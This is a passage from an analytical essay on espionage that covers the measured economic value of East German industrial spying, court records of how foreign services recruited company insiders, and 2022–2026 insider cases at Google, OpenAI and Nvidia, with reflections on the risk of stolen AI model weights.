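true ratio of recruits to volunteers = observed ratio × (chance of catching a volunteer ÷ chance of catching a recruit)

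The observed ratio of recruits to volunteers is 87 to 120, or 0.725. If the authorities are twice as likely to catch a volunteer as a recruit, the true ratio is 1.45, and recruits make up 59 percent of all spies.

| Chance of catching a volunteer, relative to a recruit | True share of recruited spies |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 27% |
| Equally likely | 42% |
| Twice as likely | 59% |
| Three times as likely | 69% |

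Nobody knows which row is right. The first row is possible because a recruited spy depends on other people who can expose him. The FBI found Kuo's name in the address book of Chi Mak, an engineer it was investigating as a Chinese agent, and then found Bergersen through Kuo. An officer who changed sides exposed Gabriele Gast. I suspect volunteers are easier to catch on balance, but the case counts alone aren't enough to tell.

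Herbig's criteria require evidence that a person spied, tried to spy or intended to, so her counts also normally leave out unwitting sources.

### What East Germany gained

An intelligence service's own records avoid this problem, since they include agents whom nobody caught. The HVA destroyed most of its files, but its electronic database, SIRA, survived. For each item from an informant, it recorded the date, the source's registration number and code name, and keywords for the contents. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) uses the database's 189,725 scientific and technical items to estimate what the spying was worth. The final version was published in 2020.

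The database lists 2,968 informants. Most were men in salaried jobs, typically engineers or employees with science degrees, and many held mid-level positions. The median informant supplied 4 items and the average was about 52, while one man at the East German embassy in Washington supplied 5,344. The economists used the keywords to assign 151,627 items to 16 industries, and two-thirds of those items concerned computers and electronics.

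Companies could order what they wanted. In November 1986 the optics firm Carl Zeiss Jena asked for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. Agents delivered manufacturing technology and a sample chip in 1988.

To measure the benefit, Glitz and Meyersson compared each industry's total factor productivity in the two Germanys. This is output after allowing for the amount of labour and capital that went into it. They then asked whether the gap narrowed faster in industries that had just received more stolen material:

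change in the gap over the next three years = ρ × (items received in the past three years ÷ East German output) + patents + existing gap + industry + year + error

Here the gap is the logarithm of West German productivity divided by East German productivity, and ρ is the effect of spying. The patent term controls for each side's own research, the industry term for lasting differences between industries such as textiles and electronics, and the year term for anything that affected the whole economy. In the 2017 draft, the estimate of ρ was −0.049. A typical variation in the flow of information was 1.4 items per million euros of output, and 1.4 × −0.049 is about −0.069. An industry with that much more stolen material therefore saw its gap shrink by roughly 7 percentage points more over the following three years.

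That is still only a correlation. East Germany might have sent its agents after industries that it already expected to catch up, which could produce the same pattern even if the spying had no effect. To address this, Glitz and Meyersson first used only the variation that came from informants who were already active at the start of the period, before anyone could know how each industry would fare in the 1980s. They then looked at what happened when informants suddenly stopped reporting, which cut the flow of information to some industries and not others. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects than the simple comparison. They also tested whether the stolen information predicted West Germany's lead over other developed countries. It did not, as one would expect if only East Germany benefited.

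I find this fairly persuasive about the direction of the effect and less so about its size. Sixteen industries is a small sample. The second method works only if informants stopped for reasons unrelated to their industry's prospects, and the economists could not establish why the informants stopped.

The headline estimate also changed a good deal between the draft and the published paper. The 2017 draft put the average productivity gap between West and East Germany in 1989 at 189 percent and estimated that it would have been 6.3 percentage points wider without espionage. By my arithmetic, East German productivity would then have been about 2 percent lower relative to the West. The published version, *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020), puts the loss at 13.3 percent. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) expresses the same result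 as productivity about 15 percent higher than it would have been without spying (1 ÷ (1 − 0.133) = 1.15), and values the return at roughly 10 billion euros a year. The Stasi's science and technology sector had about 260 full-time staff at the end of 1988, not counting informants.

According to the published findings, a relatively small number of high-quality items produced most of the benefit, and the benefit was larger in industries where East Germany was already close to the West.

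More espionage also went with fewer East German patent applications, which suggests that stealing displaced the country's own research. "It's a way to keep up," Meyersson said in a *Science* article quoted by OODA Loop, but not a way to become a world leader. The historian Kristie Macrakis judges the whole programme a failure, because secrecy got in the way of the openness that science needs. She credits it with early successes, such as copying the IBM 360 mainframe computer, but thinks it stalled on advanced computing and the memory chip. The Soviet Union's acquisitions also often led to technical dead ends, according to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017).

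These views can both be true, since East Germany could have benefited from the stolen technology and still fallen further behind in chips. The 2017 draft estimated that the gap in computers and electronics was 416 percent in 1989 and would have been 562 percent without spying.

### Would stolen weights be worth more?

East Germany obtained a sample of the memory chip and a set of documents, but it still lacked a factory with the equipment and experience to make the chip in quantity. By contrast, someone who steals model weights needs only suitable computers to use them. If a few excellent items produced most of the Stasi's returns, a complete frontier model would be an extreme example of one.

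Stolen weights might also change who benefits. East Germany gained most where its engineers were good enough to use what they received. Running a model takes less expertise than building one, so even a country with a weak AI industry could gain a lot if it had the chips. A country with strong models would gain only the difference between the stolen model and its own best one, plus whatever its researchers learned from studying the stolen model.

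However, the economists measured gains over three years, and a newer model can overtake a stolen one much sooner. Weights also don't include instructions for training the next model. A country that relied on theft might neglect its own research, as East Germany seems to have done, and would then have to steal again. The comparison is limited, though, because a capable model, unlike a stolen blueprint, can write code and help design its successor.

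Glitz and Meyersson are cautious about applying their results today. *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary from the Barcelona School of Economics, mentions East Germany's planned economy, the trade embargoes against it and later changes in spying technology. Glitz and Meyersson still expect stolen information to raise productivity in much the same way now, especially in countries with strong central governments such as China and Russia.

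Their data also can't show whether romance or friendship produced better intelligence than money or conviction, because they did not sort the informants by how the Stasi recruited them. The figures do suggest that an intelligence service might look for mid-ranking engineers in a company, since many of the Stasi's technical informants held such jobs. An AI company employs many people at that level who know something useful about how it trains its models.

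## Court records on company employees approached by foreign states

East Germany's database recorded what engineers supplied, but not how officers had first approached them. Criminal cases provide some evidence of how recruitment begins, because investigators recover messages, bank transfers and access logs, which defence lawyers can challenge in court. Between 2013 and 2019, Chinese and Saudi recruiters approached aircraft engineers, Twitter employees and Americans with government secrets through talks, office tours and offers of consulting work, and none of these approaches involved romance.

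### A paid talk for a GE engineer

Yanjun Xu joined China's Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence service, in 2003. He rose to deputy division director in the Jiangsu province bureau that collected science and technology. From 2013 he and his colleagues invited engineers from foreign aviation companies to lecture in China. Davis (2024), the appeal judge in *United States v. Xu*, explained how the visits worked. Xu called himself Qu Hui and posed as an official of a provincial science association. Before a visit he met experts from state aviation companies or the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, who told him which technology they wanted. The experts then met the visitor, and afterwards assessed what they had learned and suggested follow-up questions. Xu paid the visitor's travel costs and a fee. He generally chose people with connections to China.

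In March 2017 David Zheng, who worked on composite fan blades at GE Aviation, received a LinkedIn invitation to speak at a university in Nanjing. The sender, Chen Feng, said he ran the university's international exchange office. Zheng was going to China in May to see his family and agreed to give a talk. Chen suggested composite materials in aircraft engines as a topic. Zheng told Chen that he couldn't discuss his work or share GE's proprietary information. But he didn't tell GE about the invitation, and before the trip he copied five export-controlled GE training documents to his personal computer without permission.

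In Nanjing, Chen introduced Zheng to "Qu Hui". After the talk, Chen gave Zheng $3,500, which Zheng understood to be from Xu. Xu told Zheng he was welcome to come back and speak again.

The FBI began looking into the trip and interviewed Zheng that November. He agreed to cooperate, and prosecutors agreed not to charge him. The FBI had him tell Chen and Xu that he wanted another exchange. Xu asked Zheng for a directory of the files on his computer and warned him not to send sensitive material from his GE email account. After Xu received the directory, he asked Zheng to copy files to a portable drive and bring his work computer to a meeting. Zheng said GE was sending him to Europe that spring, so Xu agreed to meet him there and proposed a coffee shop where other GE employees wouldn't see them.

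Belgian police arrested Xu and a colleague in April 2018. Xu had blank memory cards, an empty hard drive and $7,000 in envelopes. He also had photographs of Zheng's family and of a handwritten list of questions about the fan blades. Someone remotely wiped one of the two men's four phones soon after the arrest.

At the trial, James Olson, a former head of CIA counterintelligence, used the recruitment cycle to explain the messages to the jury. He took the request for the computer as a sign that Xu was moving Zheng into "the producing stage". The jury convicted Xu on all counts in November 2021, and a year later the judge sentenced him to 20 years. *Court of Appeals affirms conviction, prison sentence for Chinese government intelligence officer* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio) describes him as the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial.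 *US swaps prisoners with China, releasing 3 convicted spies* (Rumpf-Whitten and Heinrich, 2024) reported that President Biden granted him clemency on 22 November 2024 in an exchange that freed three Americans from Chinese custody.

The GE charges concerned an attempted theft, so the sentencing judge had to estimate how much Xu intended the company to lose. He assumed a Chinese rival would take 1 percent of GE's commercial engine business for one year, which came to about $50 million.

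The messages are strong evidence of what Xu wanted. They are weaker evidence of whether Zheng would have brought the drive on his own, because the FBI was already directing him when Xu asked for the computer. Zheng did act on his own initiative when he hid the invitation from his employer and copied the five documents, both before anyone had paid him.

### Two employees at Twitter

Ahmad Abouammo joined Twitter in 2013 as its liaison with celebrities, officials and other prominent users in the Middle East and North Africa. Half of the company's users in the region were in Saudi Arabia. According to two rulings in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026), Abouammo arranged a tour of Twitter's San Francisco office for a group of Saudi entrepreneurs in June 2014. One of the visitors he met was Bader Binasaker, a close aide to Mohammed bin Salman, who is now the crown prince. Binasaker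 then asked for help verifying the prince's account. Passing on such requests was part of Abouammo's job.

The two met again in London that December. Binasaker gave Abouammo a Hublot watch, which he later tried to sell online for $42,000. Twitter barred employees from accepting gifts worth more than $100. At the meeting they also discussed @mujtahidd, an anonymous account that accused the royal family of corruption. About a week later Abouammo looked up the account in Profile Viewer, an internal tool that displayed users' email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses. He did so on six more days over the next ten weeks. In January 2015 Binasaker emailed him a dossier on the account. In February Binasaker raised a second account, which Twitter had suspended for impersonating a Saudi official, and Abouammo looked that up as well.

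In February 2015, Binasaker wired $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account in the name of Abouammo's father. A few weeks later Abouammo sent him a message that ended "we will delete evil my brother", and Binasaker replied with a thumbs up. Abouammo left Twitter in May. Binasaker sent another $100,000 in July and apologized for the delay, and Abouammo asked whether Binasaker needed anything from Twitter. A third payment of $100,000 followed in January 2016.

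Abouammo had also introduced Binasaker to a colleague, Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi engineer who helped keep the site running and was looking for work in Saudi Arabia. Alzabarah fled before anyone charged him, so the details of what he did come from allegations that no jury has tested. Wu, an FBI agent, swore to them in *Criminal Complaint*. She does not name Binasaker, but her description of "Foreign Official-1" matches him.

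In February 2015 Ahmed Almutairi, whose marketing company worked for the Saudi royal family, phoned Alzabarah and had dinner with him. Alzabarah sent Almutairi his CV. On 14 May Alzabarah flew to Washington for less than 12 hours, telling his wife that the prince's office had asked for him. Binasaker was there with an official delegation. Within a week Alzabarah began looking up users' private data, and by November he had opened the records of more than 6,000 people, about 5,500 of them on a single day.

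Wu had good evidence that some of this data reached Binasaker. On 6 June Alzabarah looked up four accounts, and later that day Binasaker saved a note in his email about the same four people. The note included the time of one user's last login, which was more recent than anything Twitter had officially given the Saudi authorities.

The FBI also found notes that Alzabarah had written to himself. He hoped for a share of a government reward, but he wanted a permanent position that would secure his family's future, and he complained that others had taken the credit for his work. He also expected help with a problem of his father's. While celebrating a promotion at Twitter that November, he drafted a message thanking Binasaker for his support and saying that their work together made him happier than the promotion did. Alzabarah seems to have acted more like a client attached to a patron than like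 someone selling information.

On 2 December Twitter questioned Alzabarah, who said he had looked at the accounts out of curiosity. The company put him on leave, kept his laptop and escorted him out. That evening he met an associate, who telephoned Binasaker, and the Saudi consul general in Los Angeles spoke to both men by phone. The next day Alzabarah flew to Saudi Arabia with his wife and daughter and resigned by email from the plane. He later worked for the prince's charitable foundation.

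FBI agents visited Abouammo at his home in Seattle in October 2018. He told them the watch was worth $500 and denied passing on any private data. When they asked for proof that the payments were for consulting, he went upstairs, spent about half an hour creating a false invoice, and emailed it to them.

In August 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo on six counts, including acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, and acquitted him on five others. The judge sentenced him to three and a half years. An appeals court upheld the convictions in December 2024 but ordered a new sentencing. Abouammo left prison in June 2025. On 11 June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned one conviction, for the false invoice, because prosecutors should have tried that charge in Seattle. It sent the case back to the appeals court. The other convictions stand, according to the Star-Telegram's *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter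 employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*.

The prosecution proved a corrupt arrangement but had no direct evidence that Abouammo handed over anyone's details. He and Binasaker communicated on WhatsApp, and investigators never recovered the messages. The trial judge thought the circumstantial evidence was significant, because Abouammo had looked up the accounts Binasaker asked about and then received a lot of money.

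Twitter kept records of these lookups but did not act on them quickly. Partnership managers had access to Profile Viewer to check verification requests and complaints, so a lookup by Abouammo could pass as ordinary work. Alzabarah's job gave him no such reason to use it, yet Twitter confronted him only after six months. The New York Times later reported that, by then, someone had warned the company that Saudi operatives were grooming him.

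### Mallory, Yeo and the offer of consulting work

Kevin Mallory was a former CIA officer with a struggling consulting business. When a recruiter contacted him on LinkedIn in early 2017, he was behind on his mortgage and $230,000 in debt, according to Giglio's *China's Spies Are on the Offensive*. He and the recruiter shared five connections. After some phone interviews, the recruiter introduced him to a client, Michael Yang, who said he worked for a Shanghai think tank.

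In *Criminal Complaint*, Green (2017), the FBI agent on the case, reported that Mallory then went to Shanghai in March and April, wrote two short unclassified papers on US policy, and received $25,000 in cash. Yang gave him a communication device and taught him how to use it. According to Green, Mallory had lost his security clearance when he left government in 2012 but still had classified documents. His contacts encouraged him to apply for a government job, which he was already doing.

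On 21 April customs officers in Chicago found an undeclared $16,500 in his bags. He told them he had been advising someone he knew through church on how to prevent bullying. In early May he used the device to discuss documents he had already sent, and offered to bring more in June. When he told Yang that his object was to be paid, Yang answered, "My current object is to make sure your security", which is close to what Cherkashin told Ames in 1985.

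Mallory also reported the contact himself. On 12 May he told an employee of a US agency that he now believed the men in Shanghai were spies, and on 24 May he took the device to a meeting where FBI agents were waiting. He said he had given the Chinese nothing beyond the two papers. He seems to have thought that the device deleted old messages, and he was surprised when some appeared as he demonstrated it. The FBI later recovered more messages, along with three classified documents, one of them top secret. A jury convicted him of conspiring to pass on defence information and of lying to the FBI, although the judge later set aside part of the verdict, as Courthouse News reported. He received a 20-year sentence. An employee's report of a contact is therefore useful to a security team, but it may be incomplete.

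Chinese intelligence recruited Jun Wei Yeo, also known as Dickson Yeo, in much the same way that he later recruited others. The main source is the Department of Justice's *Statement of Offense*, which sets out the facts he and prosecutors agreed on when he pleaded guilty in 2020. He gave a talk in Beijing in 2015, while he was a doctoral student in Singapore. People who claimed to represent think tanks then offered him money for political reports, and he came to understand that at least four of them were intelligence officers. He refused to sign a contract with the Chinese military but kept working for Chinese intelligence. One assignment was to find non-public information about the US Commerce Department, artificial intelligence and the trade war.

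In 2018, as instructed, Yeo set up a fake consulting company with the same name as a well-known American firm and advertised jobs. More than 400 people sent CVs, and he estimated that 90 percent of them were American military or government staff with security clearances. He also searched for people on a professional networking site, which began to suggest more contacts after he approached a few people. He checked the new suggestions nearly every day and said it felt almost like an addiction.

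Yeo's handlers told him to find out whether a target disliked his job, had money troubles or had children to support, and whether he and the target got on well. One man, who worked on the F-35B fighter programme, told Yeo he was short of money. A State Department employee was unhappy at work and worried about retirement. An army officer at the Pentagon, who had answered the job advert, told Yeo that his tours in Afghanistan had traumatised him. Yeo met the officer several times in the United States and paid him at least $2,000, through the officer's wife's bank account, for a report on how the American withdrawal from Afghanistan would affect China. The officer thought he was writing for clients in Asia.

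In November 2019, Yeo flew to the United States to tell the officer who the client really was and ask him for classified material. Law enforcement stopped Yeo at the airport and later arrested him. A court sentenced him to 14 months.

### How the approaches compare

| Insider | First contact | Cover story | First request | Payment | Escalation | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Zheng | LinkedIn message | University exchange | A talk | $3,500 | File directory, then work computer | FBI inquiry into his trip |
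| Ahmad Abouammo | Office tour | Business visit | Verification of an account | Watch and $300,000 | Dossier on a critic | FBI investigation |
| Ali Alzabarah (alleged) | Call and dinner | Work for the royal family | His CV | Hopes of a job and a reward | Private data of over 6,000 users | Twitter's questions |
| Kevin Mallory | LinkedIn message | Think tank | Two policy papers | $25,000 | Classified documents | Cash at customs, then saved messages |
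| Yeo's army officer | Job advert | Consulting firm | A policy report | $2,000 or more | None before Yeo's arrest | Yeo's arrest |

These relationships moved faster than Söhler's three-year courtship of Breitbach. Abouammo looked up his first account six months after the office tour, Alzabarah did so about three months after his first recorded call with Almutairi, and Mallory sent documents within about three months of the LinkedIn message. Professional cover might shorten recruitment because it gives the recruiter a reason to ask for information and pay for it from the start.

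A company would also find it hard to forbid the first steps, because engineers give talks and a partnerships manager has to meet partners. It can require staff to report outside invitations, payments and gifts, which would have revealed something in both company cases. But Twitter's gift policy did not stop Abouammo from keeping the watch, and Zheng kept quiet about a trip to a university.

The GE case is probably the closest comparison for an AI company, because AI researchers often speak at universities and conferences, and an invitation to explain a general technique would not look strange. The Twitter case is closer in the kind of access, since Alzabarah was a technical employee who could open far more data than his work required.

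### Official warnings and the number of approaches

The Five Eyes bulletin of 3 June 2026 was the first of its kind and concerned thousands of adverts, according to The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders*. The method it describes closely resembles Yeo's. IC3's text says the adverts appear on LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork, and warns that the cover companies claim to be outside China. It also warns academics, journalists and others who have only indirect access to government information.

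The Canadian Security Intelligence Service acknowledges in *Professional networking sites and online job platforms being used to target* (2026) that applicants often have no classified material to give. It is concerned that an analyst can combine small unclassified details with more sensitive reporting. New Zealand's security service, NZSIS, adds in its *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin* that people have often shared something they shouldn't have by the time they realise who is asking.

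In a video that the law firm Steptoe summarised in 2026, the FBI's head of counterintelligence, Roman Rozhavsky, warned companies that foreign officers now approach employees through AI-generated personas and online consultancies. He said their targets include source code and research data. Steptoe advises companies to train staff, including contractors and people working abroad, to report suspicious consulting requests.

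Officials also worry about people leaving their jobs. According to Liman and Beck, US agencies believe China and Russia are looking for federal employees whose LinkedIn profiles have an "open to work" banner. Mallory had been out of government for more than four years when the recruiter wrote to him. A researcher who leaves an AI company loses access to its servers but still remembers how it trains its models.

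The agencies gave no figure in the bulletin for how many people receive such approaches. Nostra Patria (2026), an anonymous website, puts the number of British targets at 20,000 or more, but this is weak evidence. Even a reliable count would need a definition, because "targeted" could mean anything from one unanswered message to a year of paid reports. The choice of definition affects the count. Yeo's advert drew more than 400 applications, but his agreed statement describes only one recruit who came from it. There may have been more, since he passed promising CVs to his handlers.

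### Approaches that never reach a court

Some kinds of court document support more confidence than others. A complaint such as Wu's or Green's has to show only probable cause, and it contains the facts an investigator chose to include. A jury verdict is much stronger, but it covers the charges and not every detail of the surrounding story. Both sides agreed to Yeo's statement, but they note that it leaves out other facts they know. In Mallory's trial, the jury saw some sensitive evidence that the public did not. The appeals court allowed this in 2022 but recognised that the practice can make a trial harder for the public to follow, according to Justia's *US v. Kevin Mallory* (2022).

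Like Herbig's counts, court cases overrepresent spies who are easier to catch. Digital invitations and bank transfers leave evidence that a conversation between friends does not, which may partly explain why professional cover is so prominent in these cases. Romance still appears in some of them. Liman and Beck describe two retired or long-serving American army officers who sent classified information to supposed women they knew only through dating sites. David Slater, whose correspondent called him her "secret informant love", received nearly six years in prison.

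Approaches that the target refuses leave even less evidence. In 2022, Jinchao Wei, an American sailor, told a friend in the navy that a man who had contacted him online was probably a Chinese intelligence officer. The friend told him to delete the contact and stop writing. Wei ignored the advice, sold thousands of pages of navy documents, and is serving a sentence of more than 16 years. If he had listened, probably nobody else would have heard of the approach.

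Employers' security offices handle some approaches without the case reaching court. IC3's bulletin mentions people who lost their jobs or security clearances as well as people who were prosecuted, but it gives no numbers. Companies also have reasons to keep such cases quiet, since publicity can embarrass them and reveal how they detect theft. To work out how often a LinkedIn message or an invitation to speak leads to a betrayal, researchers would need employers' records of the approaches that staff reported and turned down.

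## Cases at AI companies and their chip suppliers, 2022 to 2026

AI companies rarely publish their employees' reports of recruitment attempts, so most of the public record comes from criminal charges and scandals. By early December 2026, three cases directly involved the industry. A jury had convicted a Google engineer of stealing trade secrets, and prosecutors had charged an OpenAI engineer with bugging a conference room. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had resigned and returned after reports of an affair with a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence.

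| Case | Outside tie | Proved or admitted | Alleged or reported | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | A Chinese start-up that wanted to hire him | Theft of trade secrets | Intent to help China's government, which the judge found unproven | The charges concerned chips and data-centre software |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | A member of the Saudi royal family | Nothing yet | A hidden recorder, and messages urging him to work in Saudi Arabia | OpenAI has seen no sign of theft |
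| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Alice Huang, a former executive of a customer | Extramarital affairs, and a relationship with her | Her recruitment by Chinese intelligence | None reported stolen |

### Linwei Ding and Google's data-centre secrets

Linwei Ding, also known as Leon Ding, joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. Prosecutors said he began stealing from Google three years later, when an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

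The March 2024 indictment described how the start-up recruited Ding. In June 2022 the company's chief executive offered him the post of chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. Ding then spent several months in China helping the company raise money, and by the following spring he had founded his own AI company in Shanghai, without telling Google about his involvement in either company.

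Prosecutors alleged that Ding copied text from Google's files into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building, which made him appear to be at work. In December 2023 Google noticed new uploads and questioned him. He said he had wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing. Google learned about his company only after he resigned.

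The thousands of stolen pages described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models. They included designs for chips meant to give Google an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia. A rival could have used the files to build better data centres for training models, but would still have had to train the models itself.

In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors had to show that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The Justice Department pointed to his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote of raising China's computing infrastructure to an international level.

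On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts, which carry up to 15 years each, and upheld the other seven, which carry up to ten. He ruled that prosecutors had not produced enough evidence that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quoted him calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

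The court scheduled sentencing for 1 September. In October, two months after the judge's ruling, the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's business network. The sanctions covered five Chinese entities, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. They do not contradict the ruling, because the government can impose sanctions without proving anything to a jury. Ding is appealing against what remains of his conviction, according to MLex's report on the sanctions, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

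Ding's case is the best-documented theft by an insider at a leading AI company, but it supports only a modest claim about the role of personal relationships. The start-up offered him a title, a salary and shares, an ordinary commercial form of professional patronage. Prosecutors did not prove that anyone in the Chinese state was behind the offer. Ding also later founded his own company, so he may have been acting more as an entrepreneur than as anyone's source. The distinction matters less to a security team, because his outside job and fundraising trips were warning signs regardless of who was behind them.

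### Abdulrahman Alfozan and the OpenAI conference room

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at Meta, started at OpenAI in 2025 (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*). Prosecutors accuse him of hiding a listening device in a USB port on the back of a television in a conference room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. Executives often met in the room and briefed government officials and business partners there, according to prosecutors' papers described in ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). Alfozan allegedly set up the device so that it would not appear in the television's settings.

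The Justice Department released security footage from 5 October 2026 that it says shows OpenAI engineer Alfozan planting a recorder. OpenAI identified him, fired him and referred the matter to the FBI, which arrested him on 9 October. According to EconoTimes' *Judge Keeps Former OpenAI Engineer Alfozan in Custody in Recorder Case* (2026), he faces one federal count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He has not been tried and is presumed innocent.

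Most of what the public knows about Alfozan's Saudi contacts comes from a memo that prosecutors filed on 18 October to persuade a judge to keep him in jail. They wrote that he had exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026, most recently on 5 October, the date of the footage. The royal, whom they did not name, allegedly told him that Saudi Arabia was launching an AI initiative and asked him to join it. In May 2026 the royal wrote, "Saudi needs you more then the US!" and Alfozan replied "100", which prosecutors took to mean that he agreed. The royal also asked when he would leave OpenAI, and Alfozan allegedly said he would not go until his stock had vested.

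Prosecutors also said he was due to fly to Saudi Arabia on 12 October, on parental leave and with a one-way ticket. A note called "Riyadh tasks", last edited in September, listed an apartment, a job for his wife and a Saudi passport for his son. After his arrest, a Saudi military official allegedly booked and paid for the family's flight, and his wife left the country.

Some of this could be innocent. A new father who planned to move home might make the same list and buy the same ticket, and waiting for shares to vest is a common reason for staying in a job. Prosecutors wrote the memo to show that he might flee, so they had reason to include every tie to Saudi Arabia they could find. The payment for the family's flight is harder to explain as part of an ordinary move, but a government may help the family of a citizen in trouble abroad.

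The memo did not allege that Saudi Arabia had directed him to record anything. Prosecutors said he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The original complaint did not allege spying either, although Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, implied that the case affected national security. Prosecutors said more serious charges might follow.

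After the arrest, OpenAI said it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. This was the company's own finding, made early in an ongoing investigation, but it is plausible because a microphone in a meeting room is a poor tool for stealing terabytes of data. It could, however, pick up executives discussing unreleased plans, research results and the names of the people who control access. If the allegation is true, someone tried to collect staff conversations, which network monitoring cannot protect.

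The courts have gone back and forth on bail:

- On 19 October Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held, because he saw a "significant" risk that he would not return to court.
- On 24 November Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. Alfozan was to pay half, and three long-term friends guaranteed the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).
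- On 25 November prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release. They argued that his contacts with Saudi officials still gave him a reason to abandon the United States, as KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reported ahead of a hearing on 3 December.

In the dispute over Alfozan's release, his lawyer, David Rizk, wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" for the theories that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that Rizk was wrongly assuming that their investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relayed CNBC's account. In granting bail, Tse cited insufficient evidence that Alfozan was spying for the Saudi government, The Jerusalem Post reported in *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer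 granted bail in alleged spying case*. Prosecutors still had only the one charge after more than six weeks of investigation, though the bail decision does not determine whether Alfozan is guilty.

The alleged messages combine patronage with an appeal to the homeland, and they resemble those in the Twitter case, where Ali Alzabarah hoped that a powerful Saudi patron would give him a permanent position. But Alzabarah allegedly supplied data while he was still at Twitter, whereas the royal, according to prosecutors, asked Alfozan to leave OpenAI and work in Saudi Arabia. Companies and governments routinely and legally try to hire AI engineers, so an employer that treated every such message as espionage would have to suspect much of its staff.

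### Jensen Huang, Alice Huang and Megaspeed

The most publicised case concerns a chip supplier and the American export controls that bar the sale of the most advanced chips to China. Nobody has reported a theft of model weights. The case still matters to companies that hold weights because a thief would need Nvidia's chips to run a stolen model, and because the alleged method is a romance with a person at the very top of a company.

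Alice Huang helped to run Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that bought Nvidia's chips. She is not related to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, with whom she first appeared in public at an industry party in Taipei in June 2024. According to The Straits Times (2026), her husband, Kang Wei, who had known Jensen Huang for about a decade, reportedly introduced them.

On 29 October 2026 the New York Times, relying on unnamed sources, reported that US intelligence had determined that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited her to collect intelligence on Jensen Huang. The alleged operation sought information about American AI chips and possibly a way to make Nvidia push for more sales to China, according to *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang and China* (Mollman, 2026). The newspaper also reported that US authorities suspected Megaspeed of steering Nvidia's chips to China.

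*AI and spies* (2026) gives the following account, which is unverified. Nvidia's board announced an investigation on 8 November after Jensen Huang acknowledged an extramarital affair, but said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or the company's secrets. The next day, China's foreign ministry called the spying claims "entirely baseless vilification and smearing." Nvidia's shares fell by as much as 8 percent, erasing about $300 billion of market value. Huang resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him on 23 November after pressure from President Trump.

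#### What US officials have said about Alice Huang

The original report was firm, but officials have since sounded much less certain in private briefings. Jim Himes, a senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, left a classified briefing in early November unsure whether Alice Huang was a spy, according to Political Wire's *Top Intel Dem Unsure if Alice Huang Is a Chinese Spy* (2026). On 24 November, intelligence officials told congressional staff that they still did not fully understand her role, as quoted in Political Wire's *Officials Brief Congressional Staff on Nvidia Affair* (2026).

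Officials pointed the staff towards Alice Huang's reported husband, Kang Wei, whom they regarded as the more significant figure, according to Raw Story's *Secret briefing reveals 'more significant figure' in Trump ally's spy scandal* (2026), which relayed New York Times reporting. They also reportedly saw no evidence that Chinese intelligence had directed her to spy on Jensen Huang, although she stayed in contact with it during the relationship, according to Kanchwala's *Love, Not Spying?* (2026).

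If the officials are right about Kang Wei, his acquaintance with Jensen Huang may matter more than the affair. He had known Huang for years before he made the introduction, and an old business acquaintance attracts less suspicion than a new lover.

Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *Nvidia's Huang rejects spy allegations in U.S. congressional hearing* (2026) that the FBI had found nothing in US intelligence to show that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence officer or informant. The CIA had said that the available reporting did not clearly show that she had sensitive national security information or had passed any to China. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, said the Justice Department had reached no conclusion. Xinhua has an interest in stressing these doubts, but its account broadly matches what American outlets reported about the briefings.

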